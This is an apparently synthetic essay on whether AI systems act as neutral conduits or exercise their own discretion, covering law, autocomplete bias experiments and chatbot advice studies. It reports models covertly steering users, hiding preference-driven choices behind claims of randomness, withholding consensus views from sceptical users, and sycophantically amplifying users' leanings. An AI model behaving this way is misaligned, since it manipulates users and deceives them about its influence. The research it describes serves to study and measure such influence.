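# When an AI system stops being a conduit for its user, from autocomplete to autonomous agents

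## What counts as a conduit and what counts as discretion

Instruction-following AI systems use language models to turn a person's words into text or actions. The simplest propose the next few words of a sentence. Chatbots answer questions. Agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal, act on files, websites or accounts, and some work for hours on a single request. Defenders of these systems often say that the systems only carry out their users' wishes and so add no values of their own, which makes the user responsible for how generous or reckless the result is. On this view the system is a conduit, meaning that it carries a person's message or instruction without choosing or changing the content, as a telephone line carries a call.

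This defence combines two claims. The first is that the user's words settle the outcome, and the second is that whatever they leave unsettled involves no values. The first can be false while the second is true, as when a program gives a temporary file a random name that the user did not specify. A program that puts one of two job applicants at the top of a summary may settle just as little, measured in words, but its choice matters a good deal to the applicants.

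### Two legal definitions of a conduit

Lawyers have had to define conduits carefully, because a company that carries messages owes different duties from one that writes them. United States communications law defines telecommunications as the transmission of information the user chooses, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content" from one end to the other. A telephone line qualifies even though it turns a voice into a signal and back, because only the two ends are compared, and the listener hears what the speaker said.

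Under Article 4 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022), the provider of a "mere conduit" service is not liable for the information it transmits if it does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. The provider keeps this exemption if it stores the information briefly and automatically, as long as the storage serves only the transmission. The Act separately defines recommender systems, which suggest or rank information for users, so European legislators already treated suggesting as a different activity from carrying.

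Together the two definitions yield four questions to put to any system and any instruction:

1. Did the user start it?
2. Did the user pick the destination?
3. Did the user pick the content?
4. Did the content arrive unchanged?

Neither legislature wrote with language models in mind, and the answers to these questions don't determine who is liable for a chatbot. The questions are useful because they concern facts that an observer can check. A telephone call passes all four, and so does a highly capable agent when its user tells it to forward one named file to one named address. Whether a system is a conduit therefore depends on the instruction as well as the system. A spelling corrector fails the fourth question whenever it fixes a typo, but few people would say it has values, so failing a question doesn't by itself show that a system has them. The checklist identifies where something other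 than the user determined part of the outcome. The idea of discretion is needed to say what kind of influence that was.

### Discretion

An instruction's latitude is the range of outcomes it permits, and discretion is choosing among them. The term "discretion" comes from the study of officials, especially police officers. The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in 1969 that public officers have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose "among possible courses of action or inaction". Bronitt and Stenning (2011), in *Understanding discretion in modern policing*, call this one of the most cited definitions, and a very broad one. Davis's definition includes inaction, which is easy to overlook in software. An assistant that never mentions a cheaper option has also affected what the user ends up with.

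Two disputes over Davis's wording carry over to AI. One concerns the word "effective". *Exercising Judgment* (Goold 2022) explains that Davis meant to include choices officials make without authority, and that he said openly that a good deal of discretion is illegal or of doubtful legality. John Kleinig, who writes on police ethics, objects that discretion is a permission to use one's own judgment, so an officer who uses unjustified force has made a decision but has not exercised discretion. Kleinig's usage is clearer for instructions, because it separates an agent that picks one of several hotels its user would have allowed from an agent that exceeds its permission by drawing on a bank account its user never mentioned. But Davis was right that a written limit may have no effect in practice. A user who writes "keep it cheap" and hands over a payment card with no spending cap has left the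 agent to enforce the rule.

The other dispute is about whether interpretation counts as discretion. Bronitt and Stenning give the example of a police officer at a road crash. The officer first judges from the evidence whether it was a genuine accident or whether one of the drivers was careless or dangerous. On their account, this is interpretive judgment, and discretion begins only when the officer concludes that there was an offence and has to decide whether to arrest the driver, test for alcohol or seize the car. Similarly, a system that reads "Friday" as the coming Friday is interpreting, because there is a fact about what the user meant and the system can get it right or wrong. If the user asks for "somewhere nice" with no place in mind, there is no such fact, and choosing between a steakhouse and a vegetarian café is discretion. The border is not always sharp, since users have half-formed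 preferences that would emerge if someone asked.

In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished three senses of "discretion". Suppose a manager asks a human assistant to arrange a farewell dinner for a colleague. If the manager says "book a good restaurant", the assistant has discretion in the first sense, because applying the standard takes judgment. If nobody will review the booking, the assistant has discretion in the second sense, which is having the last word. Dworkin called both of these senses weak. If the manager says "anywhere you like", the assistant has discretion in the third, strong sense, because no standard binds the choice. The three vary independently. For example, an assistant may have to meet an exacting standard and still have the last word on whether the booking meets it.

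Goold recalls Dworkin's comparison of discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only as a space inside a ring of restrictions. With an AI system, the user sets some of these restrictions in the instruction, and the developer, the company that trains the model and sets its default behaviour, has already set others. "Anywhere you like" gives the system strong discretion as far as the user is concerned, but the developer's training may have made the system much more likely to choose one sort of restaurant than another. So when critics say that a system adds values "of its own", those values may well be the developer's, or an unplanned product of training that nobody chose. Either way, the user did not supply them, so the system is not a conduit. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, argues that nearly every important legal decision is partly fixed by rules and partly left to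 discretion, and the same is true of nearly everything a language model produces.

None of this credits software with deliberation. It is enough that the output fixes something that the instruction had left open.

### How the three kinds of system work

All three kinds of system work by predicting the next piece of text. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of writing and adjusts it until it predicts the next token well. Given a new opening, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) uses the opening "Once upon a", which a model will probably complete with "time". It may also produce "midnight dreary", as in Poe's *The Raven*, because developers build in some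 randomness, known as temperature, so that the software does not always pick the most likely token. An autocomplete feature runs this process for a few words, shows the result to the writer and stops.

A chat answer comes from the same process, run until the answer is complete, with the conversation so far as the opening. The important difference lies in the training. A model fresh from pretraining might follow a question with five more questions, as a page of homework does. Developers therefore train it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those verdicts, usually by the formula

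P(answer 1 preferred to answer 0) = σ(r₁ − r₀),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. The developer then trains the language model towards answers that score highly.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) brought the legal concept of discretion into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They use "alignment discretion" to mean the latitude that human or automated annotators have in deciding which output is better. They sort pairs of answers by what a list of principles implies about them. In *consensus*, at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, so the annotator has nothing to decide. In *conflict*, two principles favour different answers. For example, "take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "see a doctor"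 better follows the principle of referring people to experts, and the annotator's choice determines which principle wins. In *indifference*, no principle favours either answer, so the choice is arbitrary. These categories are useful well beyond annotation because they separate choices that weigh one good against another from choices where no principle favours either option.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public datasets of human preferences and found that the principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs of answers. When the principles agreed, human annotators still went against them 28.9 per cent of the time in a dataset from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and 14.4 per cent of the time in the other. The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to determine which answer each principle favoured,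 and they concede that many principles are too vague to apply without discretion. Still, by the time a user types a question, other people have already made many judgments about what a good answer looks like, and some of those judgments ranked one value over another.

An agent adds a loop around the model:

1. The surrounding software gives the model the user's instruction and a description of the available tools, such as web search, email or a payment service.
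2. The model generates text. This is either a closing message or a request to use a tool, with the details filled in: search terms, an address, an amount.
3. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model generates again from the longer text, and the loop runs until a closing message appears or the software halts it.

Each pass is still token prediction, but the tokens may now be a recipient's address or a sum of money. The results of earlier steps become input for later ones, so an early choice, such as searching only one district of a city, affects everything after it without appearing in the user's instruction. Developers give agents more or less autonomy by changing how often the loop must pause for a person's approval. An agent can settle matters that its user did not and still be a tool, which is what an appeals court called one such agent in *Amazon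 v. Perplexity*.

### The model-swap comparison

We can find out which matters those are by giving several models the same instruction, tools and information, and comparing what they do. Because the user's words are identical, they cannot explain any difference in the outcomes. More formally, let P(o | i, m) be the probability that model m, given instruction i, produces outcome o. If this probability changes when m changes and i stays fixed, the instruction alone did not determine o.

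Models can behave differently without differing in values. Some of the difference is noise, because temperature makes a single model vary from run to run. Each model therefore has to run many times, and a gap between models counts only if it is larger than the spread within each. Differences can also come from error. A model that regularly confuses American and European date formats will differ systematically from other models, but any user who noticed would call it a mistake. Any remaining difference reflects a value-laden choice only if the choice weighs interests or values on which reasonable users would differ. Suppose that, out of ten runs each, one model books the cheapest acceptable restaurant nine times and another books the best reviewed nine times. Neither has made a mistake, but they balance price and quality differently, and the user's request didn't specify how to do so.

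The comparison can also fail because developers train on overlapping text by similar methods, so their models may share a default. If every model on the market assumes that a celebration includes wine, swapping one for another will show no difference, and the assumption will look like part of the instruction. Asking a varied group of users what they would have wanted is a better way to detect shared defaults.

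Buyl and colleagues ran something close to a model swap by showing the same pairs of answers to several models and to human annotators. They recorded how often each sided with one principle over another when the two conflicted. From those frequencies they derived a ranking of principles for each annotator, much as chess ratings are calculated from match results, and measured the distance between rankings on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). The rankings of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from the human ones. Those models are now long out of date, and they were grading finished answers rather than carrying out anyone's instructions. Still, the result shows that a model's order of priorities can be measured and can differ from the order people apply to the same material.

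### One dinner, three systems

In this version of the farewell dinner example, software replaces the human assistant. Marta is leaving the company, and her colleague Tom wants to organise the evening. He could use any of the three systems.

| System | Tom's words | What they settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | An email to the team that so far reads "Marta is leaving on the 30th, so let's take her out for" | The recipients, the occasion, every word already typed | The next word or two: "dinner", "drinks", "a meal" |
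| Chatbot | "Suggest a plan for a colleague's farewell dinner, ten people, Thursday evening" | The occasion, the number of guests, the evening | The kind of food, the price, who pays for Marta, whether partners come, whether there are speeches or a gift |
| Agent with email, calendar, a booking site and a payment card | "Arrange a farewell dinner for Marta with the team next Thursday" | The occasion, the guest of honour, the evening, roughly who comes | All that the chatbot's plan left open, and also who counts as "the team", which restaurant, how large a deposit, the wording of the invitation, what to do if two people cannot make Thursday |

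Much of the last column is technical. It hardly matters whether the agent sends a calendar entry or an email, or which of two booking sites it uses if the terms are the same. Sensible organisers would disagree about other items, and someone gains or loses by each answer. "The team" may or may not include the contractors, a colleague on parental leave, and the manager with whom Marta fell out. A restaurant at £70 a head suits the senior staff and embarrasses the trainee. The size of a choice does not show whether it involves values. The agent may take forty steps to log in and compare free evenings without affecting anyone's interests, whereas the single word "drinks" in an autocomplete suggestion makes the evening less likely to suit a colleague who does not drink.

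The three systems also differ on the checklist. With autocomplete, Tom starts the email and picks its recipients. The system suggests text, but that text enters the email only if he accepts it, so in Dworkin's terms the system lacks the last word. The chatbot writes nearly all of the plan, but only Tom receives it, and he can ignore it. The agent is less like a telephone line on almost every count. Tom starts the task, but the agent starts each message, chooses who receives it and writes it, so there is no text of Tom's to deliver unchanged. Once the agent has paid the deposit and sent the invitations, it has had the last word in practice, unless Tom undoes its work.

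Giving the same instruction to a different model would help sort the agent's choices further. If one model consistently invites the contractors and another leaves them out, Tom's instruction did not determine whether to invite them. He could have made that choice himself by specifying eight names, a restaurant, a time and a limit of £30 a head. The agent would then be close to a conduit, but Tom would have arranged most of the dinner himself.

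## Autocomplete: suggestions the writer can refuse

Autocomplete can be called a conduit more plausibly than other systems built on next-token prediction, because the writer can ignore the grey text that appears ahead of the cursor. If Tom's email program suggests "drinks" and he wants "dinner", he types "dinner", and his colleagues never see the suggestion.

This veto is a good reason to treat the finished email as Tom's, but it doesn't make the suggestion his. He did not ask for "drinks", and the program could have proposed another word or none. We therefore need to know where suggestions come from and how they affect the writer.

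### The pronouns that Gmail does not suggest

Google launched Smart Compose, which completes sentences in Gmail, in May 2018. Four months earlier, a Google research scientist had typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the software suggested a follow-up question containing the word "him". *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), Google's paper on the system, reports that after a similar sentence about a nurse, the software suggested "her". The models had reproduced a pattern in their training text, and there is no sign that anyone at Google intended this.

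The team tried several workarounds, according to a Reuters report in Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*. None was both unbiased and useful, so the team stopped Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns at all. The ban affected fewer than 1 per cent of the suggestions Smart Compose would have made. Mashable's *Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist* reports that the ban was in place from the launch, although a Gmail product manager revealed it only later.

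Both the original lean toward "him" and the ban affected what writers saw, and the ban was a value judgment. If most investors are men, "him" would usually have been correct, and a company that cared only about saving keystrokes might have kept it. Google gave up a little convenience to avoid offending people whose gender the software guessed wrongly. Many users would agree with that choice, while others would accept an occasional wrong guess or prefer to see both pronouns. Google also barred its predictive software from producing slurs, expletives and mentions of its business rivals, and the ban on rivals is hard to explain as a service to the writer. Being able to refuse suggestions doesn't help with omissions, because writers can still type a word that Google has removed but will probably never notice that it is missing.

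The Reuters report also contains an accidental model-swap comparison. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she". Translation tools from Google, Alibaba and Microsoft translated a Turkish phrase meaning "one is a soldier" using "he", while Amazon's used "she". One phrase is little evidence of how the four systems behave in general. But translation is about as close as language software comes to carrying a message, and each tool still added a detail the original left open. If the reporters had tried only the first three tools, the soldier's sex would have seemed to come from the Turkish phrase.

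### Whose content a suggestion is

In 2013, German judges had to decide whether to attribute search suggestions to the search engine or to its users. The founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics had found that when someone typed his name into Google, the search box suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug", the German for fraud. He said he had nothing to do with either, and that no search result connected him with them. Google's algorithm chose suggestions partly by how often other people had searched for each combination.

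The appeal court in Cologne dismissed his claim on grounds close to the conduit defence. It read the suggestions as a true statement that earlier users had searched for those words or that the words appeared in linked pages. In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, overturned the decision. It reasoned that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with what they have typed, and that Google designs the feature to meet that expectation. Suggesting "fraud" alongside a man's name therefore conveyed that the two were linked.

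The judges then held that the suggestions were Google's "own" content, because Google had analysed its users' behaviour with its own program, formed the word pairs and offered them to the public. The legal protections for companies that transmit, cache or host other people's information therefore did not apply. The court added that Google's activity was not purely technical, automatic and passive.

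Google was still not liable for every harmful suggestion. Matzneller (2013) explains in *Federal Supreme Court Rules on Google "Autocomplete" Suggestions* that Google could be blamed only for failing to take adequate precautions, not for developing and using the software. Google generally had to act only once someone told it of an unlawful suggestion, because checking every suggestion in advance would have made a fast search tool unreasonably hard to run. The BGH sent the case back to the Cologne court to decide whether Google had failed in that duty. A company can therefore lose the conduit defence without becoming responsible for everything its software produces.

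One legal commentary, *Liability for Algorithm Design & Big Data (Google Auto-complete)* (2013), called the ruling far-reaching because it implies that merely processing users' data with your own algorithm makes the results your own content. In a comment below the piece, its author added that one could instead see the search terms as information that earlier users had supplied and Google had stored. But that view leaves out Google's role in delivering the words. None of those earlier users had asked Google to show the word "fraud" to strangers who typed a businessman's name. Google chose who saw the suggestion and when, so the suggestion fails most of the conduit checklist even though people had typed every word of it. The argument that users supplied the words is weaker still for a language model, which can propose a sentence that nobody has written before.

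In May 2026 a regional court in Munich considered whether the 2013 reasoning extends to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. When someone entered a publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for a scam. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and connected the publisher with companies that none of the linked pages connected it with. The court held Google directly liable and distinguished the autocomplete case because an overview supplies an answer, whereas autocomplete supplies only a query (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) predicts that treating an algorithm as a neutral conduit will not survive such rulings. The question isn't settled, since Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). The court's distinction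 is sound, because a query asserts less than an answer does, although in this case searching for the suggested query produced the false answer.

### Experiments with biased suggestions

Most of the evidence on how suggestions affect writers comes from experiments modelled on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest used an editor in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Following a hidden instruction, GPT-3 gave some of them suggestions arguing that social media is good and gave the others suggestions arguing that it is bad. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers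 to argue that social media is good, and the hostile assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35 per cent of the unaided writers.

Several of the same researchers extended this work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in all, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group had no help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could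 accept them with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing and had no autocomplete.

On a five-point scale, participants who used the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the unaided group, about an eighth of the distance from a firm no to a firm yes. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so new information alone does not explain the shift. It also seems to matter that the arguments appeared in the middle of participants' own sentences.

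In the second experiment the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so that they could measure how each person's views changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and GPT-4 leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Attitudes again moved towards the model's position, but not in the control group. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

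About three-quarters of participants who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking.

The most important result for the conduit question is that attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. These people selected themselves and may have differed from the control group from the start. However, Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the view the suggestions favoured accepted fewer of them. If that was also true here, those who accepted none began further from that view than average, and the comparison would understate how far they moved.

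Nobody yet knows why attitudes shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. The third explanation most easily fits the people who accepted no suggestions. The first two could apply to them only if the suggestions changed what they wrote in their own words.

### From biased suggestions to ordinary ones

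The researchers built in the bias in all these experiments, so the results show that suggestions can steer people, but not that the autocomplete in an ordinary email program does. We would also need to know that ordinary suggestions lean consistently one way on contested questions to conclude that.

The Smart Compose pronouns count in favour of this, since they show that suggestions can lean one way without anyone intending it. But calling investors "him" is very different from taking a position on fracking. A detail in the methods of Jakesch and colleagues counts against the idea. They first placed their hidden instruction before the participant's text, but when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model tended to continue that argument despite the instruction. To keep the suggestions on the assigned side, they had to insert a second instruction just before the participant's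 latest sentence.

Ordinary autocomplete may therefore act more like a conduit when the writer's view is already clear from the text, although it could still reinforce that view. If the writer has typed only "In my view," the model has no stated opinion to follow, and any lean from training can show more easily. The risk of persuasion also depends on the kind of suggestion. The experimental assistants supplied whole arguments, and 86 per cent of the complete sentences in the 2023 study supported the intended side. A feature that finishes "I look forward to" with "hearing from you" has little opportunity to change anyone's opinion.

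Even so, a provider could slant its autocomplete politically with a few lines of hidden text, much as it could slant a chatbot's advice, and most users would probably not notice. Naaman points out in Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. That is a fair warning about scale, but it goes well beyond the data. The researchers measured attitudes soon after a single writing session, and it is unknown whether the shift they found lasts for weeks, let alone changes a vote.

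### Influence on the writer and discretion for the writer

Influence changes what a user believes or wants, while discretion settles what the user left open. Either can occur without the other. A newspaper column may change a reader's mind without deciding anything for them. An agent that picks a restaurant for Tom and pays the deposit has made a decision for him, but may not have changed his opinions.

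Autocomplete mostly resembles the column. The clearest case is the participants who accepted no suggestions. Refusing every suggestion kept the model's words out of their essays, but reading the suggestions still changed their attitudes.

The essays were still the writers' own, but that doesn't show that the system adds nothing to what its user wants, as the conduit view claims. If the suggestions have changed what the user wants, the system can carry out the user's wishes faithfully and still have helped to form them.

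Autocomplete also involves some discretion, since the software selects one suggestion from many possible ones. That choice determines only what appears in grey as long as the writer considers each suggestion, but it begins to determine the text itself when the writer stops paying attention. In the 2023 experiment, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, but one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post. Posts written in less than 160 seconds also differed more in opinion from those of unaided writers than posts that took four to six minutes. The researchers did not assign anyone to hurry, so haste may not be the whole explanation. Still, being able to refuse suggestions gives writers less control if they don't read them. If Google had left the pronouns in, a busy writer who accepted the suggestion after "Do you want to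 meet" would have referred to the investor as a man because the software suggested it.

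## A single chat answer: advice on questions with no correct answer

Being able to reject text helps people less when they ask a chatbot for advice than when they use autocomplete, because they asked for the reply and will usually read all of it. They can check the reply if their question has a correct answer. But someone who asks whether governments should cancel student debt has nothing to check it against, so it matters a good deal whose judgment the reply contains.

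In the autocomplete experiments, the researchers chose which way the system leaned, so the results could not show how ordinary systems lean. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without telling them to favour anything. Each model's standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

### Four ways of asking the same question

The researchers collected 220 contested questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette and software engineering, and 20 on how far to trust AI. For each question they wrote two opposing one-sentence positions. They then put the question to every model in four ways, each in a fresh conversation:

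1. *Forced choice.* The model sees both positions and has to pick one.
2. *Advocacy.* The user names one position and asks for the strongest good-faith argument for it.
3. *Hypothetical.* The user has "been asked" the question, leans towards one position and wants help thinking it through.
4. *Advice.* The user leans the same way and makes the same request, but now faces the decision personally. Their plane has just landed, for example, and they are wondering whether to stand up.

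The researchers repeated the forced choice six times to determine what they call the model's own side. The phrase describes the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that it holds a belief. In the other three framings, they asked each question with the user on one side and then on the other. Two further models scored every reply, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from −4 (fully against the model's own side) to +4 (fully for it).

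Let *s*₁ be the score when the user leans towards the model's own side, and *s*₂ the score when the user leans against it. Then

own influence = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

ask influence = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2

Suppose the two replies score +3 and +1. Own influence is their average, 2, so both users hear a case for the model's side. Ask influence is 1, because the user's lean moves the reply only one point either way from that average. A model that always backs the user scores +4 and −4, which gives an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that always backs its own side scores +4 twice, which gives an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. A user who agrees with the model gets a +4 reply from either kind, and cannot tell from that reply which kind wrote it.

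### One model, two requests

In the advocacy framing, all six models did almost exactly what the user asked. Across models and topics, ask influence averaged 3.87 out of 4 and own influence was close to zero. This is about as close to being a conduit as a system that composes its own sentences can get. The model still selects the arguments, but the user has picked the conclusion, which is what reasonable people disagree about.

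The models came apart when the user asked for help deciding. These are the results for the policy questions in the hypothetical framing:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
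| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user, while Sonnet and Muse mostly declined to reach a conclusion. Grok's replies favored its own side much more than the other models' replies did, and all of its replies on student debt opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user. That description fits the student debt replies better than it fits Grok's replies overall, because on average the user's lean affected them about as much as Grok's own side did.

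This is a clean model-swap comparison because all six models received the same words. The words alone did not determine whether the user would get agreement, a verdict or neither.

The comparison within a single model matters even more here. Grok will argue for cancelling student debt if a user tells it to, and will argue against cancellation if a user who favours cancellation asks for help thinking the question through. Both exchanges take one turn and involve no tools or action on anyone's behalf. They differ only in how much latitude the request gives the model. The first request fixes which side the model argues, but the second leaves that open, so the model's training has a large influence on the reply.

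In the advice framing, ask influence fell by a further half point on average, while own influence stayed about the same. The researchers suspect the drop comes from the higher stakes of a real decision, but they did not test this. All the models pushed their own side most on moral dilemmas and least on public policy, so the table, which covers public policy, shows this tendency at its weakest.

Some of that pressure may not reflect values, because several of the supposedly contested questions have fairly defensible answers. A reply that tells a passenger to stay seated while the plane taxis partly reflects a safety rule, and one that warns an executive off a competitor's confidential files partly reflects the law. This objection applies less to the policy questions. The researchers also turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so models that reason at length before answering might behave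 differently. They used one English template per framing and no follow-up turns, and in the advice-seeking framings the user always said which way they leaned. The two judging models agreed closely (a correlation of 0.98), but nobody has compared their scores with human ones.

### Criticism without disclosure

In the hypothetical framing, 46 per cent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's own side, compared with 16 per cent when the user leaned the same way as the model. A devil's advocate can be helpful, but a true one would criticise the user's view equally often whichever view the user held. The gap was even larger for one-sided praise of the position opposite the user's, which appeared in 36 per cent of replies when the user leaned against the model's side and 4 per cent when the user leaned the same way.

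Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85 per cent never presented a view as the model's own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, which is too strong a label for some of these replies. A user who favours cancelling student debt and reads "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" knows that the reply contradicts their view, but doesn't learn that it is one answer to a disputed question, or that another company's model might have answered differently. "Covert" better fits an exchange in which Claude Sonnet 5 offered to "stress-test" the view that asking a friend about their rent is unacceptable, and ended up recommending something close to the opposite. However, Sonnet disclosed a view of its own in 42 per cent of its critical replies, far more than any other model, so a developer can evidently train a model to argue for a view and disclose that it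 holds one.

Models can also influence users without disclosing it when the user hasn't asked for an opinion. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users ask models to choose at random between two leisure activities, as a tiebreaker. The choices of the GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to match preferences the same models had stated in separate conversations, even when the researchers supplied a clock reading that the models could have used as a source of randomness. The replies mostly presented the choices as random. Many of the paper's effects are small and some of its tasks are artificial, but the result makes it harder to assume that a model's values play no part in a choice it is asked to make at random.

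### What the networks compute

A model that follows the user can still have a side of its own. Pradhan and colleagues tested for this in the three models whose weights are public, using their activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a network produces as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether the position in the prompt matched the model's own side. On policy questions Ministral followed the user almost perfectly, yet the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 53. Probes trained on one framing also worked on the others, so the signal is present even when a model is arguing whatever it was told to argue.

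To test whether this readable signal also affects the replies, the researchers took the average difference between activations when the model's side matched the prompt and when it didn't. They then pushed the network along that direction, against its own side, while it wrote. In the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's barely changed. A push of equal size in a random direction did not reverse the replies. In the advocacy framing, the replies still argued for whatever the user had requested under the same push.

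The steering evidence is rougher than the probing evidence. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at full strength, though at half strength 96 per cent were usable and shifted in the same direction. The researchers also allow that the probe may partly track something broader, such as the model's general assistant persona. If their reading is right, even when the model replies like a conduit, the network registers whether the user's view matches its own side, and training determines how much this affects the text, whether or not the developer intended it. The user can't see this effect, and a small change of wording may alter it.

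### Whether abstaining is neutral

Sonnet and Muse gave almost identical results on policy, but when the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 per cent. Muse was leaving out positions that it would state under a different prompt, and Sonnet had few such positions. This difference matters little to a user who wants to make up their own mind.

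Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that even staying silent means taking a side, because it favours whichever party is already stronger. This is plausible when a country stays out of a war. In a private conversation, silence favours whatever the user was already inclined to do. If an employee leans towards keeping quiet about fraud at work and gets no verdict, they will probably keep quiet. This is a serious objection to an adviser's silence, since an adviser might owe something to the people being defrauded, but not to a conduit's, since a conduit is supposed to leave the user's inclination unchanged.

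A better objection is that deciding a question is too contested to answer is itself a judgment, and that it can depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Google's Gemma took a position on climate change in only 52 and 58 per cent of its answers to two groups of sceptical users, compared with 96 to 100 per cent of its answers to everyone else. No single non-answer is slanted, but Gemma was least likely to state the scientific consensus to the users most likely to doubt it.

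The form of abstention matters too. A flat refusal tells the user nothing. A bare fact can look like an endorsement. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools and learns only that the current share is 30 per cent. The other common approach is to set out both sides, and Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, found that this works better than one might fear. They define the neutral reply by considering only replies that cannot gain approval from one side without losing it from the other, and choosing the one for which the two sides' approval is closest to equal. A refusal may show no slant and still fail this test because both sides dislike it.

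Researchers asked 7,434 Americans to rate replies on 20 divisive issues. When a reply gave each side one short paragraph, approval from the two camps differed by less than 5 per cent on average, and was less than 10 per cent lower than for replies that agreed with the reader. Approval does not show independence, because a reader can approve of a reply that steers them. The researchers also had to instruct a model to write the balanced replies. By default, four of the five models they tested won more approval from liberals, and Grok was the exception.

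In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) suggest another alternative, in which the model would simulate the opinions of people from a relevant population, summarise them, and tell the user whose opinions it had simulated. The model would still have discretion, because it would choose the population unless the user adjusted it, but that discretion would be more visible.

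Some people don't mind being influenced by AI. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), only 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

### Whether agreement carries a message or amplifies it

Ministral, Qwen and GPT look most like conduits in the table because their replies follow the user's leaning, but Ministral's replies also express more confidence than the user did. Adding and subtracting its two measures gives average scores of 3.34 when the user leans towards Ministral's own side and −2.74 when the user leans the other way. The judges' instructions describe a score of 3 as "clear, strong" support, while the user had said only "I am leaning". A conduit should not turn a hesitant remark into a confident one, still less return it to the user as a second opinion.

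Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone has some evidence *d*₀, forms a hypothesis *h*\* and mentions it to a chatbot. An unbiased source would take the next piece of evidence, *d*₁, from the world. An agreeable chatbot instead offers the kind of evidence one would expect to see if *h*\* were true. The person takes it as independent and updates by Bayes' rule:

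*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

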